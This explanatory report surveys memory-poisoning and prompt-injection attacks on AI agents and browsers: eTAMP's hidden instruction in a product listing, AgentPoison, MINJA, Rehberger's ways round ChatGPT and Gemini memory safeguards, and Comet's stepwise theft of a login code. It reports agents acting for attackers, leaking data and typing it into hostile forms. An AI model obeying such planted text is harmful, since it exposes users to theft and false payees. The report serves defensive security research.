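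Research on other kinds of agent memory has found that attackers do not always need write access. *MEMSAD* (2026) contrasts AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that required it, with MINJA, a 2025 attack that planted false records through ordinary queries in 98.2% of attempts. Patlan and colleagues had already noted that their ElizaOS attack did not need write access either, since the agent's own software saved a stranger's message.

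Text from a hostile page can also corrupt a stored plan. *My Claude Code Skill Got Flagged by a Security Scanner* describes a planning add-on that Othman Adi maintains for Claude Code, a programming assistant. The add-on keeps the plan in a file and rereads it before every tool call. It also allowed web searches, so if the assistant saved text from a hostile page in the plan, that text would return to the context before every later action. Adi removed the add-on's web permissions and added a rule that web content must go in a separate file. The rule is an instruction to the model, so it could fail as other prompt-based defences do. His tests checked whether the planning features still worked, but did not include an attack.

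At least one AI browser stores its plan in a similar way. According to Strawberry's *Plans and todos*, each chat session has a plan file that the agent creates and updates with ordinary file tools. The browser displays the plan in the chat, and users can approve it before the agent starts, which would help them catch a false step already in the plan. A step added after approval would need separate approval.

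### Results on newer models

The web-agent study used GPT-4o for Agent-E's planner and Browser-use's controller, and GPT-4o mini to operate the browser. Both are among the older models in the CrAIBench tests. Patlan and colleagues report that initial experiments with stronger reasoning models suggested lower success rates, but they left a full evaluation to later work. There appears to be no published repeat of these tests on current models.

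PEAR is the closest later test of a planner. Dong and colleagues added harmful instructions to the planner's initial input in two systems, one using GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano and the other using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks aimed at harmful actions, such as setting up recurring payments to the attacker, succeeded in 82.0% of attempts on the GPT system and 88.6% on the Gemini system. Privacy attacks succeeded in 72.7% of attempts on the GPT system and 78.5% on the Gemini system.

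The researchers instead altered the subtasks in transit from the planner to the other model, which is closer to editing a finished plan. Harmful actions then succeeded in 60.6% of attempts on the GPT system and 85.4% on the Gemini system. These attacks also require access to the agent's internal messages. The agents used simulated tools instead of websites, and the models date from 2025.

Tests on 2026 models have concentrated on longer-term memory, but some are relevant here because they separately measure what a model does once false text has reached its context. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), models then took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations. In *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna were lower, at 14–24% across five memory systems, but rose to 29–64% after another model had repeatedly rewritten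 the false text to make it more effective. Newer models therefore remain vulnerable, and the wording of the false text makes a large difference, as it did in the Agent-E tests.

In an example from *Bad Memory*, a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a stored rule telling it always to recommend an Amex credit card and refused to follow it. It explained that a rule about finance was out of place in a file about general behaviour, contradicted another rule about brand neutrality, and had the insistent wording typical of an injection. A context-chained step is written to avoid this kind of mismatch. Opus also left the rule in the file for the user to delete, so it would still be there in the next session.

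## A product page that causes actions on another website later

An attacker needs only a seller's account to write a product description, whereas altering an agent's stored plan requires access to the place where the software keeps it. In April 2026, Zou and colleagues at Penn State and Amazon Web Services tested whether ordinary text on one website could enter an agent's memory and cause an unrequested action on another website during a later task. They call the attack eTAMP (Environment-injected Trajectory-based Agent Memory Poisoning). It is a form of indirect memory injection that targets trajectory memory, the raw record of past pages and actions.

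### From a guitar listing to a forum

The study's example begins with a user who asks an agent to buy a red guitar.

1. The agent reads a listing in which a seller has hidden an instruction. The instruction concerns a different website, so the agent ignores it for now and buys the guitar as requested.
2. The software saves the record of the task, including the full text of the listing.
3. Later, the user asks the agent to look for reviews of the guitar on Reddit. The software searches its memory for similar tasks, finds the shopping record and adds it to the context.
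4. On Reddit, the agent follows the seller's instruction and opens a web address that the user never mentioned.

The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, and does not know what the user will ask for or when. The attacker only needs to guess that someone who looks at a guitar in a shop may later look it up elsewhere.

Zou and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a choice of text x. The agent π performs task T_A on website E_A, which contains x, and the software stores the result as memory m_A. The agent later performs task T_B on website E_B. The attacker wants to maximise the chance of an unrequested action g in that later task:

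max over x of P(g ∈ Traj(π, T_B, E_B, m_A))

subject to Eval(Traj(π, T_A, E_A(x))) = Eval(Traj(π, T_A, E_A))

Traj is the sequence of observations and actions in a task, and Eval checks whether the task succeeded. The second line requires the shopping task to have the same outcome with or without the hostile text, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

The instruction therefore needs a conditional trigger that describes the situation in which the agent should act. All the triggers in the study depended on which website the agent was visiting. The researchers tried three wordings. A plain version was presented as important and told the agent to disregard other instructions. An "authority" version imitated a system notice about an error and presented the attacker's address as a way to recover. The third, which they call frustration exploitation, added the condition that the agent was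 having trouble with the site, for example because its clicks had no effect.

The triggers almost never fired early. In ten sets of full runs on undisrupted websites, the agent took the attacker's action during the first task in 3 of 2,819 attempts.

The attacker's web address was designed to post a five-star product review on the test forum, and to put a product into an express checkout on the shopping and classified-advertisement sites. An attack counted as successful if the agent opened the address, so the results measure unrequested steps towards a purchase, not completed payments.

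### Why permission for each website may not help

Suppose an AI browser lets its agent act only on the website that the current task requires. While the agent is buying the guitar, it may use only the shop. The seller's text contains no instruction to act there, so the browser has nothing to block. When the user later sends the agent to the forum, the browser lets it act there, and the attacker's address is on the forum. The agent then follows the instruction it read at the shop without leaving the site it is allowed to use.

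This kind of permission controls where an agent acts, but not whose text led to the action. Site-by-site approval in the ChatGPT extension for Chrome has the same gap in principle.

Zou and colleagues infer this from the order of events. They did not systematically evaluate defences or defeat a deployed permission system, so their abstract overstates their evidence in describing the attack as "bypassing permission-based defenses". Limiting which websites an agent may use would still stop it from sending the user's address to the seller's own domain, if the user had never approved that domain. Narrower permissions could block more of the attack. An agent allowed to read the forum but not post there could not publish the review, and one allowed to compare prices but not open a checkout could not start the purchase. Software that recorded where each memory came from could also prevent text from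 a shop from directing actions on other sites.

### Results on six models

The tests used WebArena and VisualWebArena, two sets of tasks on locally hosted copies of a shop, a classified ads site and a Reddit-like forum. The researchers first ran the tasks without hostile text and listed the products and posts the agent saw. They used embeddings to match those items with later tasks on a different site, which produced about 280 task pairs for each of six models.

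The attack worked best on GPT-5-mini, succeeding in 32.5% of pairs. The highest rate was 23.4% for GPT-5.2 and 19.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 figures come from runs in which the researchers deliberately made the websites malfunction. GPT-5.2 was nearly as vulnerable on websites that worked normally, where the authority wording succeeded in 22.3% of pairs and the plain wording in only 1.8%. Repeating the user's request at every step, which might have kept the agent on its task, did not help. The authority wording then succeeded in 25.2% of pairs.

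The rates also varied with the direction of the attack. The table lists the site where the agent read the hostile text and then the site where it was supposed to act.

| Model and wording | Website disrupted? | Forum to classifieds | Forum to shop | Shop to forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain | No | 0% | 0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, frustration | Yes | 13.1% | 26.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.2, authority | No | 42.9% | 12.9% | 14.3% |
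| GPT-5.2, frustration | Yes | 32.1% | 31.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, plain | No | 2.4% | 11.8% | 40.0% |

Zou and colleagues suggest that some agents are more willing to post a review than to make a purchase because less is at stake. That would fit the behavior of GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. But GPT-5.2 opened the checkout address on the classifieds site three times as often as the review address, even when nothing was wrong with the sites. Users cannot assume that an agent will be more careful when money is involved.

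The researchers conclude that more capable models are not necessarily more secure. GPT-5.2 completed more of its tasks than the others, yet it followed the authority wording about nine times as often as GPT-5-mini did. This may be partly because GPT-5-mini more often overlooked the attacker's text, rather than resisting it. When the researchers asked each model to find the hidden instruction in a long record, GPT-5.2 found it every time, while GPT-5-mini found it in 42.5% of cases. A later version that reads long records better could lose this accidental protection.

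The recall test is only a rough measure, though. GPT-OSS-120B found the instruction in only 6.7% of the records but obeyed the same wording in 14.5% of the attacks, so it must sometimes have noticed text that it didn't report when asked. The model also often returned empty answers.

### When clicks stop working

The researchers interfered with clicking, scrolling and typing to imitate an unreliable website. They call this condition Chaos Monkey, after a Netflix tool that deliberately causes failures. Some clicks did nothing. In one run, the agent typed "Place for Karaoke lovers" and the page displayed each letter as the next one in the alphabet.

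On GPT-5-mini, the frustration wording succeeded in 3.6% of pairs on normal websites and 32.5% on disrupted ones (about 10 and 91 of the 280 pairs). Zou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents become more likely to follow questionable instructions when they have trouble completing a task. A person whose payment form keeps failing might likewise try a "recovery" link they would otherwise ignore.

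Two simpler explanations could account for at least some of the rise. First, the frustration wording tells the agent to act only if it is having trouble, and the disruption makes that condition true. An agent that followed the text literally would therefore act more often on disrupted websites without being any more gullible. Separating these effects would require comparing normal and disrupted websites using the plain wording, which does not mention trouble. Second, the researchers raised the agent's step limit from 15 to 37 in the disrupted runs, giving it more than twice as many opportunities to take the attacker's action.

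Disruption also affected models differently. It raised the success rate of the frustration wording from 2.1% to about 12% on Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba, but lowered it slightly, from 5.3% to about 4%, on the smaller Qwen3-VL-32B. The result therefore does not establish that frustration makes agents in general nine times easier to manipulate. It is still a practical warning, because real websites have slow pages and broken buttons, and an attacker can write text that takes effect when an agent encounters them.

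### What the test supplied for the attacker

These agents completed at most about 18% of their ordinary tasks. An agent reliable enough to pay bills might get stuck less often and so set off the frustration trigger less often, but it might also be better at carrying out the attacker's instruction. The study cannot determine which effect would be larger.

The main experiments also guaranteed that the hostile text was in memory. The researchers knew which product or post connected the two tasks, so they inserted the text into a saved record of the first task instead of waiting for an agent to find it. They call these controlled records pseudo trajectories. In a smaller set of full runs, agents browsed freely and reached the hostile page between 58.5% and 77.7% of the time. Because some runs missed the page, the success rate of the plain wording against GPT-OSS-120B fell from 19.5% to 13.5%.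 Among the runs in which the agent did see the text, the rate was 17.9%, close to the controlled result. This reasonably supports the use of pseudo trajectories, but the published comparison leaves out GPT-5.2 and disrupted websites, so the two highest figures were not checked in this way.

The experiment also guaranteed that the agent would retrieve the hostile record. It had no working memory search. The researchers paired related tasks and placed the earlier record directly in the context of the later one, assuming that a real system would have found it. According to *MemVenom* (2026), a study of attacks that use both text and images in web agents' memories, an attacker must get the agent to recall the hostile memory reliably and then make that memory dominate the agent's next action. The eTAMP percentages measure only the second step. A user with months of browsing history might have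 dozens of records about guitars, and the agent might never retrieve the hostile one.

### AgentPoison and MINJA

Two earlier attacks dealt with retrieval directly, but each required something that eTAMP does not. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the attacker could write a few records into the agent's memory and that the user's request would contain a particular phrase. The attack software searched for a phrase that would place the embedding of any request containing it far from those of normal requests. The hostile records contain the same phrase, so a memory search finds them when the phrase appears in a request and rarely otherwise. In tests on driving, question-answering and healthcare agents, the search retrieved hostile records 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, although those records made up less than 0.1% of the memory.

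*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that removed the need for write access to the agent's memory. The attacker uses the agent like any other customer, asking for one product and adding an explanation of why the agent should choose a different one. In further requests, the attacker shortens the explanation until the memory contains what looks like a normal request followed by the wrong choice. When another customer asks for the first product, the agent retrieves these examples and copies them. On a simulated web shop, the attack redirected 77.4% of requests with GPT-4 and 98.9% with GPT-4o.

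MINJA works only if the attacker and the victim share an agent's memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents perform better with many examples. Zou and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic because agents typically keep a separate memory for each user. Whether memory is shared depends on the product. ElizaOS shares its history among users, but there is normally no reason to share the memory of an AI browser that remembers one person's shopping.

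*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the MINJA tests for relying largely on idealised settings. The original MINJA results suggest that the amount of ordinary material in memory can matter. On one set of medical records, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, but on the shopping agent it stayed above 96%. The attacker in the shopping test submitted 15 hostile requests for each product, while eTAMP relied on a single saved record. MINJA's higher percentages therefore do not show that it is more dangerous than eTAMP to someone with a private memory.

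### Summaries and real memory searches

eTAMP tested only raw records, so it could not show whether consolidated memory would drop the seller's instruction. Several later studies examined this, although none of them is a direct repeat of eTAMP on websites.

Yang and colleagues added hostile text once to the result of an agent's tool, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Unlike eTAMP, the test included a functioning memory search. The memory system Mem0 extracts facts from each session, which removed some attacks, but it still stored some version of the hostile text in 61% of runs, compared with about 98% for the other four systems. After an automated process improved the attacker's wording for each system, Mem0's rate rose to 77%.

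The memory systems did not always retrieve the hostile text they had stored. Before the wording was optimised, A-MEM, which searches linked notes, retrieved it in 90% of later tasks, while Graphiti, which returns facts about relationships, retrieved it in only 33%. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the attacker's text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system, and in 9–46% with the optimised wording.

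A fuller memory gave considerable protection. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation and then mixed different kinds of task, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks. This is the best available evidence of how much eTAMP's guaranteed retrieval might inflate its results. But a single mistaken transfer may be enough to cause harm, and with the system called Memora, the agent acted for the attacker at least once in 45% of these runs.

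When an agent acted on the hostile text, the software could save that action as another memory, which then looked like a precedent. With the improved wording, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained hostile text included these later entries. A user who deleted the original note might leave them in place.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* compared two open-source personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. Both summarise long conversations into permanent memory, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. Repeating a false claim got it into OpenClaw's memory in 45% of these attacks and into Hermes's in 85%. Across all types of attack, the rate of storage multiplied by the rate of later influence averaged about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults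 its memories only when the agent decides to search. In the web page tests, the researchers supplied the hostile text as a labelled block instead of having the agent browse to it, so these figures don't measure attacks on live sites.

Attackers can also write text to survive being summarised. *MemPoison* (2026) reports an attack designed to pass through selective extraction and remain easy to retrieve, and says it still worked after defenders paraphrased the text. *MemForm* (2026) found that individually valid experiences can together lead to unreliable behaviour, and that defences at one stage of memory formation did not necessarily protect the others. For example, a shopping agent might turn several genuine purchases from one seller into a general preference that the user never expressed, and a filter for hostile text would not catch it.

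## False facts saved by consumer AI assistants

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini keep a consolidated memory of short statements about the user, like "The user is vegetarian". A model selects and rewords what goes into this memory, so an attacker's text has to make it through both steps. If it does, it is stored in a list of facts about the user rather than as part of an old web page.

### How an assistant decides what to save

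Pulipaka and colleagues describe two common memory designs. In one, the chat model uses a memory tool when something seems worth keeping. In the other, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and extracts facts. That program runs on its own schedule, so any hostile text is already in the conversation when it runs.

When OpenAI introduced memory in 2024, ChatGPT used the first design. The security researcher Johann Rehberger examined it in *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. If a user asked ChatGPT to remember that they liked cookies, the model called a tool named "bio", and the screen showed "Memory updated". According to the security company Tenable, ChatGPT's software appends these memories to OpenAI's system prompt. A false memory may therefore carry more authority than the web page it came from.

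Users seldom ask an assistant to save a memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT created 96% of entries without a detectable command from the user, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) put the share at 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. The first study searched for phrases that signal a request to remember, so it may have missed some requests worded unusually. OpenAI's policy lets ChatGPT save whatever seems useful for later, even without a request.

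The range of material that memory can draw on has also grown. OpenAI's October 2026 help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. Anyone can email a Gmail user, so some of this material may come from strangers.

### Commands and false facts

A false fact saved in an assistant's memory might be a new account number for the electricity company, a support number for the bank, or a rule that payments under £500 need no approval. Unlike a saved command, such as one to send a copy of every message to a web address, it doesn't instruct the assistant to do anything.

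An attacker may still need a command to get the false fact saved, but the memory need not include that command. When the next bill arrives, the agent finds only a statement about where the electricity company takes payment, so a filter that looks for instructions has nothing to detect.

The memory software can also make a doubtful claim look more certain. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator, and both stored it as a plain fact. Kwon then tested five models as agents that decided whether to grant Alice access to files she was only allowed to view. Given a flat statement that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests, apparently every one that an administrator could make. When the memory included the word "probably", the two Claude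 models granted none and the other three granted 24–40%.

Kwon concludes that agents respond to confident wording and ignore the source. That is mostly right, although Claude Haiku's rate fell to 47% when the memory attributed the claim to a user. The scenarios were small and hand-built, so the percentages matter less than the difference between confident and hesitant wording.

Saved memories can cause errors even without an attacker. In another test, Alice really had been an administrator but had lost the role in a conversation that the memory software never saw. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem. A supplier's outdated bank details could cause the same kind of error.

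### Forcepoint's travel assistant

Faizan's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a false fact, involving a company's travel assistant that can browse the web and remembers booking preferences. Forcepoint, which published the example, sells security products for AI agents.

1. An attacker publishes a travel advisory designed to rank well in searches. Hidden near the bottom is text for AI systems, which names ABC Travel Support as the official emergency booking provider and asks them to remember it.
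2. The assistant opens the page through a browser tool. A separate program converts the page to plain text and includes the hidden part, so the model cannot tell which sentences a person would have seen.
3. The assistant saves the provider as a useful fact.
4. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled. The assistant finds the memory and recommends ABC Travel Support.

An agent that worked only from screenshots would miss text hidden this way, but the attacker could put the same claim in the visible advisory, where it might look ordinary.

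Faizan's demonstration is constructed, and he labels it a concept. The accompanying program contains no language model. It searches the sample page for phrases that Faizan put there, writes the matches to a file, and repeats them when a question contains words such as "travel". He wrote the program so that the false fact always gets through. The demonstration therefore only illustrates how an attack could work, although ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* presented it as research showing that AI agents can be duped.

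The program also has a defence that gives each memory a risk score. It adds 25 points for each of four patterns, such as words like "provider" or "urgent", and another 25 if the user has not confirmed the memory. A score of 50 blocks the memory. An accurate note about the user's usual travel provider would reach 50, while a false payee written as a bare account number would score 25 and pass. Faizan's fuller design is better suited to payments. It adds points for banking details, and if a new memory contradicts an old one, it holds the new one until the user confirms it. That could catch a changed account number, but the first time the user pays someone, there is no earlier memory to contradict.

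### False memories in ChatGPT and Gemini

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that outside content could add entries to ChatGPT's memory. His blog, Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a linked Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. ChatGPT saved each item listed in the document as a separate memory and used these memories in a new conversation. It at first refused to save anything from the web page, but Rehberger got past this a few times, for instance by having the page request both an image and a memory. OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

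In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a web page made ChatGPT's Mac app save a command to its long-term memory to load an invisible image from the researcher's server. The image's address contained the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies, so the server received every later conversation. OpenAI blocked this leak in September 2024, but web pages and documents could still create memories.

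Other security companies found more ways to alter an assistant's memory. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes a way around a safeguard in which ChatGPT leaves browsing to a second model that cannot access the user's memories. Tenable's researchers made the second model include instructions in its answer, and ChatGPT followed them. A hostile comment under a popular article could therefore change the memory of a user who only wanted a summary. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and its advisory records no fix. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how a shared file was used to save a command that leaked data before every answer. These reports do not establish whether the attacks still work in October 2026.

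Google's Gemini generally would not use its memory tool while reading untrusted content. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes a way around this. Rehberger uploaded a document about Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document made Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain facts if the user replied "yes", followed by a question asking whether the user wanted to learn more. He replied "yes", and Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

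The user did say "yes", but to a different question. As with CrAIBench's confirmation prompt, the model determined what the user had agreed to. Google rated the attack's likelihood and impact as low, and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the facts. Rehberger's post does not mention a fix. Techzine reports that Google had responded to earlier data leaks by restricting the links Gemini could display, but had not addressed the delayed trigger.

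### A forged request from another website

LayerX, which sells browser security, reported a different kind of attack in October 2025, days after the launch of ChatGPT Atlas. According to LayerX, the attack begins when a logged-in ChatGPT user clicks a link to a hostile page. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request with the user's session token attached. ChatGPT's server accepts the request as the user's own and adds the attacker's instructions to memory.

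This is cross-site request forgery, an old web attack. It is a form of direct memory injection because the memory is saved without any decision by the model. A more cautious model would therefore not stop it, but ordinary web security measures can, such as requiring each request to include a secret value that other sites cannot read.

The instructions were saved to the user's account, so they applied in every browser and on every device the user logged in from. In LayerX's example, the user later asked ChatGPT for some code, and ChatGPT added a line that fetched a program from the attacker's server. It also gave a mild, easily overlooked warning. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) quotes LayerX's claim that corrupted memories could also lead to data theft, but the published example covers only code.

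LayerX withheld the technical details, which protects users but prevents others from checking the result. It reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its account mentions no reply or fix. The flaw affected ChatGPT in every browser, so OpenAI's closure of Atlas in August 2026 would not have removed it.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

Rehberger and LayerX attacked their own test accounts. Microsoft (2026) looked for attempts on real users and found them in links sent by email. Over 60 days, its researchers collected 50 different prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The links were typically behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One prompt promoted a financial blog as the place to go for cryptocurrency advice.

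The text arrives as the user's own request, so this is direct prompt injection, and tags that mark web content as untrusted would not help. Free tools let any website add such a button. Every company Microsoft identified was a real business promoting itself, not trying to steal money. But many of these sites also have comment sections, and an assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

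Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the claim. It says that success varied by product and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a business losing its reserves after biased investment advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft says it now filters known attacks in its own assistant, Copilot, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours that others had reported.

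### Would a false payee lead to a payment?

None of these cases ended with an assistant paying an attacker. The ElizaOS agent did send test coins to the wrong address, but its false memory was a forged log containing an explicit rule about transfers. It is still an inference that a consumer assistant could pay a false payee. The assistant would have to save the payee, retrieve it when the bill was due, use it instead of any other account number available, and complete the payment.

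The first two steps are plausible with recent models. Pulipaka and colleagues inserted false memories into documents, with wording improved by an automated search, and tested 700 combinations of document and attacker's goal. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to influence an agent's actions. When a separate program managed memory, the whole sequence from document to later behaviour succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of conversations and in up to 66% of closely related agent tasks. The researchers had rebuilt the assistants for testing, so these rates may not match those of the actual products. The rates are far higher than the rate at which outside text got programming assistants to rewrite their notes in *Bad Memory*, perhaps because a dedicated memory tool makes saving easier.

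Less is known about which account number an agent would choose. In a budget test by Kwon, agents with an outdated budget in memory that was too high decided wrongly about two-thirds of the time. Marking the memory as unverified reduced this to 6% for Claude Sonnet but made no difference for GPT-4o mini. Telling agents not to trust the memory stopped nearly all the errors, but in the access test it also made them refer every request to a human, even when the memory was correct. Adding a second source worked much better, and three models made no mistakes when Kwon gave them an accurate staff directory as well as the false memory about Alice.

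An electricity customer can check the agent's saved payment details against the company's website, but someone paying a builder for the first time may have only an invoice and the agent's memory. A false support number can do harm even if the agent pays nothing, because the user may call it and give their details to a stranger.

### What users can see and delete

ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all let users view and remove saved memories. However, OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may leave out details, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced the answer.

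ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a conversation may not delete the memories saved from it. If a hostile document adds a false payee to ChatGPT's saved memories and the user deletes only that memory, the old chat remains, and ChatGPT may draw on it again if it can refer to past chats.

| User's action in ChatGPT | Effect | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a chat | Removes the conversation | A saved memory created from it |
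| Delete a saved memory | Stops later chats from using that entry | The original chat, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Choose "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The information and its source |
| Turn memory off | Stops personalisation | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use if the user turns memory on again |
| Disconnect an app | Stops future access to it | Chats that already used its content |

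To remove a false fact fully, the user has to delete the memory, the chat, and any file or email that contains it. Finding the false fact is harder. Microsoft advises users to delete any memories they don't remember creating, but ChatGPT creates about 95% of entries without being asked, so that advice would apply to nearly all of them. A false account number for a real supplier would be especially easy to miss. Reading an unfamiliar document in a temporary chat is safer, because the chat does not create or update memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

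## Passwords and personal data in AI browsers

A false fact in a chat assistant's memory causes harm only if the assistant or the user later relies on it. An AI browser, however, can act immediately on any site where the user is logged in. The same-origin policy, which normally stops one site from reading another's data, does little to limit what the browser's AI can do.

That rule is the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) defines an origin as a page's scheme (such as https), host (such as www.bank.com) and port (a number identifying a service on that host). Under the policy, a script (a program that a page runs in the visitor's browser) cannot read pages from another origin. If a user has a bank account open in one tab and a hostile page in another, the hostile page cannot read the balance. The policy also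 covers iframes, which are pages embedded inside other pages. Many advertisements are iframes, so an advertisement beside an open email cannot read the message.

But the policy doesn't restrict the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can do the same, because the email it reads stays in its context when it moves to a different site. If hostile text then gets the agent to enter the email into the attacker's form, the browser handles this as ordinary reading and typing.

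*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that AI browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy even when nobody was attacking them. Some of these violations are unavoidable, because copying a delivery address from an email into a shop's order form moves data between origins. A complete ban on such transfers would block many of the tasks people want an agent for.

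### Tests on seven AI browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026. They built small websites on two domains and put a different statement about someone called Alice on each page. For example, they wrote on an outer page that she liked cats, and on a page embedded in it from the other domain that she liked horses. They then asked the agent which animals Alice liked. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two domains.

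They recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once, and repeated failed attempts at least three times in new chats. The table gives their main results. A "No" means the agent did not show the behaviour in these tests, perhaps because the model declined, so a better-written request might still succeed.

| Product | Read an embedded page from another site | Read a password displayed as dots | Typed into a form when asked | Used past chats in other tabs |
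|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas (agent mode) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The first four products could read data from another site and type it into a form, and an attacker needs both abilities to steal the data. Edge's agent freely read the user's other open tabs but could not type what it read into a page.

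The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas. They asked it to summarise a page that contained hostile instructions and an embedded page from another site. Atlas included the embedded text in its summary and typed the summary into a form, which the page submitted automatically. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. That version is more realistic because sensitive sites generally block embedding or treat the user as logged out when embedded, whereas many ordinary pages display third-party advertisements.

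OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection. The objection is partly fair, because the injection was simplified and the test pages held no private data. In a separate test, the researchers told each agent to do whatever the page said, and Claude, Comet and Gemini refused even then. The study therefore doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed. It does show that these four products protect a user from a hostile page only as well as their models resist prompt injection. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes data theft in other tests and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It does not name the products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

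Memory can also carry information between domains. Near the end of the experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for everything Alice liked, and it listed seven animals from pages on both domains. A hostile page that the agent had summarised earlier could have added an eighth without prompt injection, by falsely stating that Alice liked it. Atlas sometimes mixed up which tab a statement had come from.

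Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different origins, "likely because they were revising and compressing their memory". This is plausible, but the experiments were not designed to identify causes. The researchers describe a phishing page that gives a false phone number for the user's bank. The agent might recognise the page as fraudulent, but weeks later its memory might contain the number without the warning. The researchers demonstrated only the conditions for this, and as with other saved false facts, the agent would still have to retrieve the number and treat it as true.

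### Tricks designed for people

An attacker may not need hidden instructions. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* examines traditional web deceptions alongside prompt injection. The paper lists 20 attacks, of which 18 were implemented and 14 were run on four major models from several vendors. It reports that the attacks worked on all four models, and that ten older web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once page content can influence the agent. Playtech's *Browserul care face totul în locul tău poate vedea totul despre tine* gives examples of such deceptions, including a page that falsely claims the user must log in again and a form that asks for data the task does not require.

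The study describes the agent as a confused deputy, a program that lets someone without authority direct how it uses its own. A person asked to log in again while reading a recipe might wonder why, but an agent may treat the request as one more step in the task. Because the attacks carried over between models, switching models is unlikely to solve the problem. The study shows which attacks are possible, but the risk to a user also depends on how often they work.

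In an example from *The Agent Clicks Approve*, an agent gives other software access to the user's account without revealing a password. The user asks the agent to read an update about a billing system and summarise the next steps. A note on the page claims that an access review is holding up the work and suggests that the agent approve it. The link leads to a different site, where approval grants the access. Changing the password later may not remove that access, so the user would have to find the permission and revoke it.

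### One-time codes in email

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an early example in August 2025. As Playtech describes it, the attack on Comet had five steps:

1. An attacker hides instructions in a Reddit comment, and the user asks Comet to summarise the page.
2. Comet opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
3. It causes Perplexity to send a one-time login code to that address.
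4. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
5. It posts the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker can see it.

The attacker doesn't need the user's password. A one-time code sent by email confirms only that whoever enters it can read the mailbox, and here the agent reads the mailbox on the attacker's behalf.

Email is one of the most damaging accounts to lose because many other services use it to reset passwords and confirm logins. Someone who gets into the user's email can often reset the passwords for their electricity, shopping and social network accounts, even if the agent isn't logged in to any of them. By comparison, someone who gets into only the electricity account can see a bill and an address, and may find a saved card. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from sensitive sites such as banks. This protects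 the bank's own pages, but not every other account that can be reset through the user's email.

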